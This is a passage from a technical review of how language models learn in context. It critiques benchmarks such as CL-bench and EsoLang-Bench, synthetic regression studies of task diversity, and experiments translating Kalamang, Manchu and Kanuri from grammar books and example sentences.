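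Dou and colleagues report that two other models agreed with the grader, GPT-5.1, more than 90% of the time, and that human annotators who checked 100 of its judgements found over 90% of them accurate. If these figures refer to whole tasks, they are less impressive than they sound, because a grader that failed every answer would agree about 80% of the time. Even if the grader is reliable, small differences between models don't mean much. The reported margins, such as ±0.5 points for GPT-5.1, cover only the variation between three runs. The choice of tasks adds a standard error of 1 to 2 points, depending on how strongly results within the same context are correlated.

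Dou and colleagues concluded from the 11.8% in the last category that inducing laws from data is harder than applying rules stated in the context. Their more detailed scores only partly support this. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, well above its overall average, but only 16.8% of those based on observational data. Most models stayed below 11% in simulated environments, where the difficulty may have little to do with inferring laws. The last category also has the longest contexts, averaging 16,700 tokens, and length has a large effect on scores. Most models solved roughly 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% with contexts over 32,000. A fair test of induction would compare contexts of equal length, with the law stated in one version and left for the model to find in the other.

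In the other three categories, the context states the rules, so those scores effectively serve as a stated-rule control. The low scores among them suggest that the tasks are hard even when the rules are given. A human baseline would help show how hard, but Dou and colleagues did not collect one.

### What the failures consist of

Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type of error, and an answer could have several. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55.3% ignored something in the context, 61.5% misused something in it, and 35.3% broke a formatting requirement. Weaker models ignored the context in more of their failures, with Doubao 1.6 the highest at 66.3%. The rate of misuse stayed between 60% and 66% for all ten models. Better models therefore seem to miss less of the context, but when they fail, they misuse it about as often as the others.

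Zhong and colleagues looked at individual criteria instead. GPT-5.1, at medium reasoning effort, met 76.0% of the criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. It missed exactly one criterion on 281 tasks. Allowing one miss per task would raise its score to about 37%, so the 22.6% figure depends heavily on the all-or-nothing rule. The ranking of models may depend less on that rule. In *CL-bench Life* (2026), a companion benchmark built from everyday material such as bank statements, the stronger models stayed ahead wherever the pass mark was set.

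Many of the criteria have little to do with knowledge of the subject. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a model has to find anomalies in a stream of events. The context requires the log to contain the exact flag `Sequence_Gap_Warning` if a reserved event number is missing. A model that notices the gap but describes it in its own words fails. Zhong and colleagues call such requirements specifications. They classify 55.4% of all criteria as testing specifications and 22.6% as testing content, with the rest ambiguous. On the 281 tasks where GPT-5.1 missed only one criterion, about three quarters of the missed criteria tested specifications.

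They conclude that specifications are a key bottleneck, and their results give this some support. Their full procedure of listing the requirements, checking the draft against them and repairing it raised the score by 5.6 points, while none of twelve methods for retrieving information or checking answers raised it by more than one. But specifications do not appear to be harder than other criteria. The pass rates that Zhong and colleagues list for each type average about 77%, almost the same as the rate for all criteria together. Specifications cause most of the failures largely because there are so many of them.

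Whether missing a requirement such as the flag counts as a failure to learn depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The model can learn about the flag only from the prompt, so in a broad sense a model that omits it has failed to use its context. But an evaluator testing whether a model can learn a fictional legal system would not want the result to depend on the layout of the verdict. For that purpose, the share of content criteria met is a better measure than the share of tasks solved.

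The same finding weakens the evidence that the content is new. Dou and colleagues removed the contexts from 1,000 tasks and found that GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of them. *ContextGuard* (2026) takes this as support for treating CL-bench as a test of context learning. The result does show that the tasks depend on the context, but Zhong and colleagues found that a model could not infer 76.7% of the specifications from the user's question alone. Those specifications make up about 42% of all criteria, or seven in an average task. Without the context, a model that already knew the subject perfectly would still fail nearly every task, because it could not know which flags, formats and checks the grading required. A better baseline would leave the specifications in the prompt, remove only the subject matter, and report the share of content criteria met.

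### EsoLang-Bench: familiar problems in obscure languages

Unlike CL-bench, *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) includes a control, which is the same tasks in a form familiar to the models. It has 80 programming problems, 20 at each of four difficulty levels, ranging from adding two numbers to classic algorithms. Models had to solve each problem in five esoteric programming languages, which people design as jokes or experiments and rarely use in practice. All five can in principle express any program that Python can. A solution counts only if its output exactly matches the expected output on six hidden tests.

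The table gives the best score that any of five models reached under any prompting method, together with the number of public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that carry the language's tag:

| Language | What programs consist of | GitHub projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands that act on a tape of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
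| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Commands laid out on a two-dimensional grid | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to functions, with no variables | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | The script of a play | 11 | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in Python, so the problems were not too hard for them. In the esoteric languages, no model solved anything above the easiest level. The 11.2% is the nine problems that GPT-5.4 solved in Befunge-98 when it could revise its program up to five times after seeing the error messages. Lack of information doesn't explain the failures either, because every prompt contained documentation of the language, and one author wrote working solutions to most of the problems using only that documentation and an interpreter for testing.

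Adding three solved examples to the documentation made almost no difference. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. The scores they list for each model and language give an even smaller average gain, about 0.3 points, and all of that net gain comes from GPT-5.4, which went from solving two problems to seven in Befunge-98. They contrast this with an earlier study by Wang and colleagues of languages derived from Python, in which examples raised accuracy in one language, Pyth, from 16.7% to 30.8%. Examples seem to help more when the new language resembles one the model knows, which fits the idea that their benefit comes partly from recognition.

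The kinds of error differ between the languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 mostly wrote valid programs that did the wrong thing, for instance by losing track of the position on the tape. In Whitespace, no model produced a valid program, because the models kept adding visible characters even when instructed to use only spaces, tabs and line breaks. A low score in Brainfuck therefore reflects trouble using the language's rules to solve the problem, while a low score in Whitespace reflects a failure to follow the rules at all.

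Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap mainly to the scarcity of these languages in training data, but their own table does not support that explanation. Models did best in Befunge-98, which has fewer GitHub projects than Whitespace and far fewer than Brainfuck. Shakespeare has the fewest of all, yet models did better in it than in Whitespace and Unlambda. With five languages and scores this low, the order could easily be due to chance.

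The difficulty of the languages themselves could also explain the low scores. Their inventors made them awkward on purpose, and adding two numbers takes far more steps in Brainfuck than in Python. The Python scores rule out hard problems as the explanation, but not hard languages. Sharma and Chopra reply that models have solved olympiad mathematics and open research problems, so difficulty alone should not push scores down to single digits. That is not very convincing, since skill at proofs is little evidence that a model can keep track of a memory tape without mistakes. The models also had no tools, so they could not write a Python program to generate the Brainfuck, as a practical programmer might.

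The documentation was in every prompt, so there is also no baseline without context. Some of the few successes may draw on what the models already knew about Brainfuck, which dates from 1993. This matters little while scores are close to zero, but it will matter more as they rise. To limit contamination, Sharma and Chopra planned to add at least 40 new private problems every six months, starting on 1 November 2026, and to retest all the models on them.

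Testing models on new problems in the same languages will not separate the effect of a language's scarcity in training data from the effect of its difficulty. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that this would require an artificial language with syntax as complex as a familiar language's, and control over how much of it a model sees in training.

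## How training limits the tasks a model can learn in context

Researchers train a small model from scratch on sequences of numbers instead of natural language, so they know exactly which tasks it has seen, and then test it on others. The method goes back to *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022), which used transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models.

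Each training sequence has the form x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on, with a different function f for each sequence. The model is trained to predict each f(x) from x and the pairs before it, reducing the squared error of its predictions. To test the model, the experimenter picks a function that never occurred in training, gives the model some pairs and asks it to predict f(x) for a new x. If the predictions improve as pairs are added, the model is learning in context. Garg and colleagues found that a transformer trained on linear functions could learn unseen linear functions about as accurately as least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data.

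However, their training used a new function for every sequence, and the test functions came from the same distribution. The result therefore doesn't show what happens when training covers only some of the possible functions.

### Two ways to solve a regression problem

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, restricted training to a fixed list of M tasks. Each task is a weight vector w, a list of D numbers, and the output for an input x is

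$$y = w\cdot x+\varepsilon$$

where ε is random noise with variance σ². In their main experiments, D is 8, the noise variance is 0.25 and a sequence has up to 16 pairs.

If the M training tasks are the only ones that exist, the best possible predictor checks how well each of them fits the examples so far and averages their weight vectors accordingly:

$$\hat{w}=p_1w^{(1)}+\dots+p_Mw^{(M)},\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{e^{-E_1/2\sigma^2}+\dots+e^{-E_M/2\sigma^2}}$$

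where Eᵢ is the sum of the squared errors that the i-th task's weights make on the examples so far.

Raventós and colleagues call this predictor the dMMSE estimator (for discrete minimum mean squared error). If instead the weights can take any value, following a standard normal distribution, the best predictor is ridge regression:

$$\hat{w}=\left(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I\right)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

Here X holds the example inputs, y holds their outputs and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty that shrinks the weights slightly towards zero. This shrinkage matters most when there are few examples.

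dMMSE and ridge regression can give very different estimates, even with a single weight. Suppose the training tasks were the slopes 1 and 3, the new task has slope 2.2 and, for simplicity, every example is x = 1, y = 2.2. After one example, dMMSE estimates a slope of 2.66 and ridge regression estimates 1.76. After ten examples, dMMSE gives 3.00 and ridge gives 2.15. With more examples, dMMSE puts more probability on the wrong slope, 3, because the right one is not among the training tasks.

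To find out which estimator a trained transformer resembles, Raventós and colleagues gave all three the same prompts and averaged the squared difference between their predictions:

$$\Delta=\frac{\operatorname{mean}\left[(t-r)^2\right]}{D}$$

where t is the transformer's prediction for an output, r is the estimator's, and the mean covers every output in every prompt. A small Δ means that the transformer behaves like the estimator, though it may arrive at its predictions by a different calculation. The same comparison works outside regression. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) defines a "memorizing" and a "generalizing" predictor for classification and sequence modelling too, with dMMSE and ridge as the special case for linear regression.

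### How many training tasks it takes

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like dMMSE, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression much faster than dMMSE's did. With 32,768 training tasks, it did as well as ridge regression even on new tasks halfway between two training tasks, where dMMSE failed.

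Raventós and colleagues place the threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks because the effect of further training reverses there. Training on more sequences from the same tasks made the transformer more like dMMSE below the threshold and more like ridge above it. The shift towards ridge is odd because dMMSE has the lowest achievable training loss, so the transformer learned to handle new tasks by failing to minimise it.

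The transformer may have been unable to store so many tasks precisely and blurred them together. To test this, Raventós and colleagues built a blurred dMMSE, which replaces each training task with a cloud of similar ones, and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than the blurred dMMSE.

The threshold depends on the set-up. It was lower for a smaller transformer, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) also lowered it. When D rose from 8 to 16 and 32, the threshold rose only from about 2¹⁴ tasks to 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with D.

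The general solution may not last. Below the threshold, small transformers first approached ridge and then drifted away from it as training continued. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) finds a similar order in kernel regression, a simpler method than a neural network. As the amount of data grows, kernel regression learns the average training task, then the general solution, and finally memorises the training tasks. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyses a model of documents built from hidden topics. In this model, the general solution appears first if the topics are diverse enough, but the specialised one eventually replaces it, and greater diversity only delays this. If regression works the same way, crossing the threshold only postpones memorisation. Raventós and colleagues saw no such reversal above the threshold in small transformers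 trained for two million steps, but much longer training could still produce one.

### Training tasks from one part of the range

The new tasks in these experiments came from the same normal distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead removed a whole region of tasks from training. Each task's weight vector had ten dimensions and length 1, so the tasks lay on the surface of a sphere. Training tasks came only from a cap around one pole. A cap with an angle of 90° covers half the sphere, and one of 180° covers all of it. Test tasks came from narrow bands at chosen distances from the pole, up to nearly the opposite side.

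Models trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. With larger caps, they did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks 175° from the pole, which are 55° from the nearest training task when the cap ends at 120°. Here too the models did better than a perfect Bayesian learner whose prior was the training distribution. That learner could only choose tasks inside the cap, so its best answer for a task outside would be one at the edge. Models trained on caps of 45° or more beat it on the far side of the sphere, though their errors there were still substantial when the cap was smaller than 120°.

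The missing region is smaller than the angle suggests. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near the equator, so a 120° cap covers about 94% of it. With noise in the outputs, the transition moved to about 135°, where the cap covers over 99%. However, the share of the surface covered can't determine the transition, because the transition stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where such a cap covers only 75%. Changing the number of layers didn't move the transition either. In a classification task, Goddard and colleagues found the transition at about 135°. When the functions to be learned were small neural networks, it was at about 60° or 135°, depending on how they sampled the networks' weights.

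They then varied the number of training tasks together with the size of the cap, training 480 models in all. The results fall into three regions, which they call phases:

| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks far outside the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | High error | High error |
| Many, from a small cap | Low error | High error |
| Many, from a large cap | Low error | Low error |

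The boundary for tasks outside the cap is diagonal, so the number of tasks needed depends on how widely they are spread. The boundaries also depend on the cut-off for low error, which was a normalised error below 0.01.

Specialised models had an advantage inside a small cap. They needed fewer examples than least squares to make good predictions, because training had already ruled out most weight vectors. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) likewise describes a trade-off between identifying the right task from the context and generalising to new tasks. An evaluator who tests only familiar tasks with few examples could therefore rank a specialised model above a general one.

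### Generalising within a task, within a problem and between problems

In Goddard and colleagues' main experiments, every task is still a linear function. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the kind of function changes, and defines three levels of generalisation. In this paper, a task is a family of functions, such as a·sin(x) with any amplitude a, and a problem is a set of such families. For example, single waves form one problem and sums of waves form another.

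- Intra-task generalisation means handling a new amplitude of a wave from training.
- Intra-problem generalisation means handling new sums after training on at least one kind of sum.
- Inter-problem generalisation means handling sums after training only on single waves.

They trained two transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Both saw the waves sin(x), cos(x), sin(2x) and cos(2x). One also saw sin(3x), while the other saw sums of sin(x) and sin(2x) instead, so that both had five kinds of function and equally many training samples. After 30 to 39 examples, their average squared errors were:

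| Test functions | Trained on single waves only | Also trained on one kind of sum |
|---|---|---|
| The four single waves | 0.00002 | 0.00004 |
| Sums of sin(x) and sin(2x) | 0.039 | 0.0001 |
| Six other kinds of sum | 0.051 | 0.0017 |

Both models generalised within a task. The model trained only on single waves did badly on sums. Including one kind of sum in training cut the error on the other six kinds by a factor of about 30, although it was still about 40 times higher than the error on single waves.

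Products of waves were harder. On sin(x)·cos(2x), which no model saw in training, the error was 0.023 for the model trained only on single waves. It fell to 0.0076 after training on one other product and to 0.0022 after training on four. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that the average error for all products fell by a similar factor, but that average includes the products each model trained on.

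The boundary between one problem and another depends partly on how the problems are defined. Any sum of these four waves is a linear function with four weights, one per wave, so training on single waves means training only on weight vectors with one non-zero entry. Described this way, the failure on sums looks much like the failures Goddard and colleagues found with small caps, and the model fails at "inter-problem" generalisation because its training covered too little of a single space.

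### Learning a new function or selecting a known one

These experiments turn the earlier distinction between task recognition and task learning into a more precise dispute. One side holds that a transformer facing an unfamiliar task only selects the best match among functions it learned in training. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, provided early evidence for this view. They trained a transformer on a mixture of straight lines and sine waves. The model could identify the type of function from the examples and fit it well. But its predictions became erratic when the function was the sum of a line and a wave, with both contributing substantially.

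Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, trained separate transformers on linear functions, on quadratic functions and on small neural networks, and tested each on the other two kinds. Given enough examples, each model's error approached that of the best fit available within the kind of function it was trained on. A model trained on linear functions thus treated quadratic data as if it were linear. The models trained on linear functions and on quadratic functions also showed a spike in error when the number of examples equalled the number of weights, as linear regression does.

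The same authors question the evidence from tasks with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". They trained transformers on a numerical version of such a task, in which the model has to compute a linear function, find an earlier example with a similar result and copy its label. When training included enough different labels, a model could use labels it had never seen. But when the underlying function was quadratic instead of linear, it failed even though the right label was in the prompt. A model can therefore use new labels without being able to learn a new rule for assigning them.

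Raventós and colleagues' results are the main evidence on the other side. A model that only selected from its training tasks could do no better on average than dMMSE on those tasks, and it would make the same errors as dMMSE on new ones. Transformers above the threshold avoid those errors, so they must be estimating weights that were not among the training tasks.

The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different steps. The transformers seem to first select a family of functions they know from training, then learn the particular function within it from the examples. Sometimes, though, a model does not settle on one family. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained one model on linear functions with either 2 or all 20 weights non-zero. For functions with about four non-zero weights, its predictions fell between those of models trained on only one of the two kinds.

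Researchers still disagree about how general the learning within a family is. A model that had learned least squares could find a weight vector in any direction. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, argue that transformers have not learned it. As Goddard and colleagues describe the experiment, the transformers failed on test tasks at right angles to all the training tasks. This test is harder than a missing cap because training never required the model to use the part of the input that now determines the answer. Training on a wider variety of directions helps. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) shows theoretically that sufficiently varied low-dimensional sets of tasks allow generalisation to regions with zero probability in training.

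Limits also appear when the inputs change instead of the function. In *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) found that transformers withstood mild changes in the distribution of x but not severe ones. Goddard and colleagues suspect that this was because the training inputs lacked variety, and in their own test they saw a noisy transition as input variety increased. Variety also matters outside regression. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025), a transformer could get every training sequence right by relying on position alone. It learned to copy by content, which also works when the positions change, only if the training data was diverse enough.

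On this evidence, in-context learning can go well beyond the individual tasks in training, but only if those tasks vary in the ways the new task differs from them. None of these experiments shows a transformer reliably inferring a kind of function that training gave it no way to represent. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that no learner could succeed on tasks totally unrelated to its training, so the useful question is how closely related they must be.

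### From small models to large ones

The numbers from these experiments do not carry over to large language models. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks, let alone count them, so an evaluator cannot look up the equivalent of a threshold of 2¹⁴ tasks. The problems are also very different. In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a "significant gap" between problems like linear regression and what models trained on natural language can do. To narrow this gap, they had models infer artificial languages from sample strings.

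The general pattern has some support in larger models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3, a language model from Meta, to fit functions. Despite its extensive pretraining, it could learn combinations of functions from examples only if its fine-tuning had included some combinations. They also fine-tuned two versions of LLaMA-2 to call software tools, one on requests that need a single tool and the other on requests that need several. The test requests needed new combinations of tools. With examples in the prompt, the multi-tool version was right 32.0% of the time and the single-tool version 26.3%. Most of that difference was present without examples, when the scores were 29.0% and 24.1%. The examples added 3.0 points for the multi-tool version and 2.2 for the single-tool version, which is only weak evidence that varied training improves in-context learning itself.

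Wang and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 a new rule for assigning words to ten labels. The rule was a random linear function of the model's internal word vectors, unrelated to the words' meanings. LLaMA-3 scored close to the 10% expected from guessing, but did much better when it only had to find an earlier occurrence of the same word and repeat its label. A GPT-2 model trained on the task could do it, so the task is learnable. However, failure on such an arbitrary rule is poor evidence about rules that a person might write down.

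Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on artificial languages. A grammar builds each string by repeatedly replacing a symbol with a sequence of others until only digits remain. At the lowest level, for instance, one symbol becomes either 3 1 or 1 2 3, with equal probability. The models received only sample strings, without instructions, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. The researchers then tested whether the models gave unseen grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with one error. The score, AUC, is the chance that a model gives a random grammatical string a higher probability than a random ungrammatical one, so guessing scores 0.5.

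On the original language, every model reached an AUC above 0.99 when fine-tuned on enough samples, such as 512. With in-context learning on up to 32 samples, the average AUC ranged from 0.59 for the Llama-3 family to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Fine-tuning also did better in most models when both methods used the same number of samples.

Ghosh and colleagues then tested the same models on five more languages, made by changing one to five of the grammar's rules. The first change turned 1 2 3 into 1 3 2. Fine-tuning had done better than in-context learning on the original language, but the two scored nearly the same on all five new ones, and both did well only on the language with one changed rule.

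The decline with distance is hard to interpret as a failure to learn, because the models were given no samples of the changed languages. Every string has five or eight places where the first changed rule can apply, and it applies in each with probability one half. About 98% of the strings in even the nearest language therefore violate the original grammar, and a model that had learned that grammar perfectly should reject them. The scores measure how much the unchanged rules still help in spotting an error. The distances are also uncertain, because the replacements printed for the fourth and fifth rules are identical to the originals. Either the paper contains a misprint or the last three languages are the same. An experiment closer to the regression studies would put samples of the changed language in the prompt and measure how many the model needs as more rules change.

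Another of their experiments provides better evidence that training limits in-context learning. They kept the grammar but replaced the digits with letters or with tokens that rarely occur in pretraining. For Qwen-2.5-7B, in-context learning was worst with the rare tokens, while fine-tuning was much less sensitive to the change. The rules were identical, so their difficulty cannot explain the drop. This partly separates the two explanations that EsoLang-Bench does not distinguish, although it tests unfamiliar symbols rather than unfamiliar rules.

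None of these experiments used reasoning models, which can write out a hypothesis and check it against the examples before answering. A transformer that predicts the next number directly cannot do this. The small-model results therefore do not rule out that a large reasoning model could combine functions that a small transformer can only choose between.

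## Teaching the same task by examples, instructions or explanations

A prompt can convey a new task through examples, an instruction that states the rule, or explanations of how the rule produces each answer. The presentation gap between two of these forms measures the effect of form only if both convey the same content, which they seldom do.

Suppose the rule is to move the last item of a list to the front. The example A B C → C A B fits this rule, but it also fits moving the first two items to the end. Distinguishing the two rules requires a list of a different length, such as A B C D, which becomes D A B C under the first rule and C D A B under the second. A one-sentence instruction removes the ambiguity, but it may leave out things the example shows, such as that spaces separate the items and that the answer contains nothing else. A model could therefore do better with either form simply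 because that form gave more information about the task.

### Making the comparison fair

To match the content, the evaluator can list the facts that each probe requires and check that every presentation supplies them. In the list task, this would mean adding a four-item list to the examples and a remark about spacing to the instruction. The evaluator can also give each version to someone who doesn't know the rule and see whether they can work out all the answers. An exact match is unrealistic for something as large as a language, but the evaluator can still find out which facts appear in only one version.

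Length also matters, because a longer prompt may contain more information or make the relevant part harder to find. Evaluators can pad the shorter prompt with irrelevant text of the same kind, but padding can itself reduce performance, so they should also test the unpadded version.

Each presentation also needs several versions, with the instruction paraphrased and the examples varied in choice and order. If paraphrasing an instruction changes accuracy by 10 points, a 5-point gap between one instruction and one set of examples is weak evidence about instructions and examples in general.

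Finally, the evaluator should test each form alone and both together, which makes four conditions with the no-context baseline. If a form helps a lot alone but adds little to the other, the two probably convey much of the same content. An evaluator who tested that form only by adding it to a prompt already containing the other could wrongly conclude that models cannot use it.

### Kalamang from one grammar book

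Kalamang is a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no presence on the web, so language models' training data contains very little of it. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues built a benchmark on it called Machine Translation from One Book. The materials include a grammar book, a word list and 375 pairs of sentences in Kalamang and English (*Cartridges*, 2025). *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in early tests of translation into Kalamang, Tanzer and colleagues' system scored 45.8, a human who did the same task scored 57.0, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, later scored 59.1.

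The grammar book contains over a thousand translated example sentences as well as explanations, and the scores don't show which the model learned from. They therefore don't establish the natural reading, that a model could learn a language from a description of its grammar. To separate the two, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, divided the book into a parallel part, containing the translated sentences and words, and the remaining explanations, then gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They also merged the benchmark's two sets of 50 test sentences into one set of 100.

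They scored the translations with ChrF++, which measures how much of the wording a translation shares with a reference translation. It counts matching sequences of one to six characters and of one or two words. If P is the average share of the model's sequences that also occur in the reference, and R is the average share of the reference's sequences that the model produced, then

$$\text{ChrF++}=100\times\frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

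which gives R more weight than P. A perfect match scores 100, but a high score doesn't guarantee the right meaning. If the reference is "the dog ate the fish", the translation "the fish ate the dog" scores about 78.

| Material in the prompt | Tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations from the book | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Parallel part of the book | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
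| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's sentence pairs, reformatted | 15,600 | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| The same pairs with glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| A few pairs chosen for each word of the test sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The first four rows are the four conditions of a fair comparison. For translation into Kalamang, the explanations raised the score by 11.6 points when added to an empty prompt, but by only 3.6 when added to the parallel part. So most of what the model gained from the explanations was also available from the parallel sentences. For translation into English, adding the explanations to the parallel part made no real difference.

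Aycock and colleagues attribute the remaining 3.6 points to vocabulary, since the explanations also mention Kalamang words. They fitted a line predicting the score from the share of the test set's distinct words that appear in the prompt, and every prompt fell within the line's 95% confidence interval. Vocabulary is enough to account for the scores, but this doesn't rule out a small contribution from the grammar, because prompts that cover more words also differ in other ways. They also found no relationship between score and prompt length, but they compared only three versions of the book in each translation direction, too few to detect much.

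The whole book has a smaller advantage, 0.7 points, when compared with the glossed sentence pairs. A gloss is a linguist's piece-by-piece analysis of a sentence, and so a compact form of grammatical explanation. In a sentence about a dog eating a fish, for instance, the word *sor=at* has the gloss "fish=OBJ", which shows that *sor* means fish and that *=at* marks the object of the verb. The book's prose therefore adds little to sentences that already come with a grammatical analysis, but this doesn't show that grammar is unhelpful. Glosses raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 7.1 points, though they made no difference for translation into English.

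The last row shows how much the choice of examples matters. Translation into Kalamang scored 4.5 points higher with the selected pairs than with the whole book, though the pairs were less than 1% as long.

For languages the model already partly knew, the explanations could make translation worse. When Gemini translated into Guarani, a South American language, it scored 26.6 with no help, 25.8 with a grammar book's parallel examples, 22.2 with the whole book and 19.3 with only the explanations.

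Aycock and colleagues then tried two tasks that depend more directly on grammar: telling a genuine Kalamang sentence from a copy with some words moved, and writing the gloss for a sentence. They also wrote a summary of the language's grammatical features, such as word order, using a standard database. Combining this summary with the parallel part gave the best overall results on the first task, up to 3 points above the parallel part alone. On the second, the combination got 46.1% of the word parts right, compared with 45.4% for the parallel part, 40.1% for the whole book and 21.0% for the explanations. The 0.7-point lead is too small to mean much on 97 test sentences. But the whole book did worse than the parallel part even at glossing, so a poor match between grammar books and translation can't be the only problem.

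Shaw and colleagues repeated the Kalamang test with a stronger model, GPT-4.1. It scored 16.1 with no reference material, 40.5 with the grammar, 54.2 with parallel sentences and 55.1 with both. The last two scores each have a standard deviation of about 3, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

They also tested Kanuri, a language with about 9.7 million speakers in Central Africa, and asked a linguist who did not know it to translate the same 102 sentences using the grammar and a dictionary. Native speakers translated the results back into English, and an English speaker judged how well they preserved the meaning. A score of 100% would mean that the judge had no preference between these translations and a native speaker's. The model scored 21% with the full grammar and 29% with only the sentences taken from it, while the linguist scored 27%. These differences are within the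 margin of error. The linguist's low score suggests that the model's low scores reflect the limits of the materials as well as its difficulty in using them.

### Manchu, one resource at a time

In *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), Pei, Liu and colleagues studied translation from Manchu, an endangered language of northeast China, into English. They added resources to the prompt one at a time, keeping the best version of each before adding the next. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 337 sentences. BLEU counts matching sequences of words, while SBERT uses a neural network to compare meanings, so differences in wording lower its score less.

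| Prompt | BLEU | SBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence split into stems and suffixes | 3.1 | 33.5 |
| + dictionary entries | 7.6 | 61.1 |
| + ten similar translated sentences | 8.8 | 61.4 |
| + grammar excerpts with examples | 8.9 | 60.4 |
| + instructions to analyse the sentence step by step | 8.5 | 59.0 |

The dictionary accounts for nearly all the improvement. Ten randomly chosen sentences barely helped, while similar ones raised BLEU by 1.3 points. Pei and colleagues conclude that grammar hardly helps, and they attribute the drop caused by step-by-step analysis to mistakes in the intermediate steps.

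However, the grammar excerpts were at a disadvantage because they were added after dictionary entries that already explained the suffixes, which carry much of the grammar in Manchu. The study shows that the excerpts added little to those entries, but not what they would have contributed on their own.

Its control for prior knowledge is more useful to other evaluators. The researchers disguised Manchu with a simple cipher, replacing each vowel with the next vowel and each consonant with the next consonant, so that *amban* became *encep*. They changed the dictionary and example sentences in the same way, so the prompt still contained everything needed to translate, but knowledge of real Manchu no longer helped. Scores generally fell only slightly, with the largest drop for DeepSeek-V3, so the models were relying mostly on the prompt. The unfamiliar spellings may also explain part of the drop,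 since Ghosh and colleagues found that rare symbols alone can impair in-context learning.

### When grammatical descriptions help

Language models can now translate from grammatical descriptions in at least some cases, contrary to the broad claim that they cannot. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) gave models a formal grammar for a pair of invented languages and no example translations. Each rule in the grammar has one side per language. For English and Japanese, for instance, one rule could pair "verb, then object" with "object, then verb", and other rules would pair individual words. The grammar determines the correct translation, so they could require an exact match instead of measuring overlap with a reference.

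GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards several thousand rules, and fell noticeably once sentences were longer than 20 words. Changing the word order between the two languages made almost no difference, so the model could apply reordering rules. Its errors were more often choosing the wrong word from the new vocabulary, leaving a word untranslated or omitting one. GPT-5 also did worse when the target language used Cyrillic instead of Latin letters, and it got no sentence right in Hebrew script with vowel marks, although the grammar was equally difficult.

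Petty and colleagues say these results temper Aycock and colleagues' conclusion. But they tested GPT-5, a much stronger model than Aycock and colleagues' Gemini 1.5 Flash, and they gave it a formal grammar, which is complete and unambiguous, while a grammar book is written for linguists and leaves much out. Running GPT-5 on the divided Kalamang book would help show whether the model or the type of description explains the different results. Petty and colleagues also didn't test examples, so their study shows that a description can be sufficient but not how it compares with examples.

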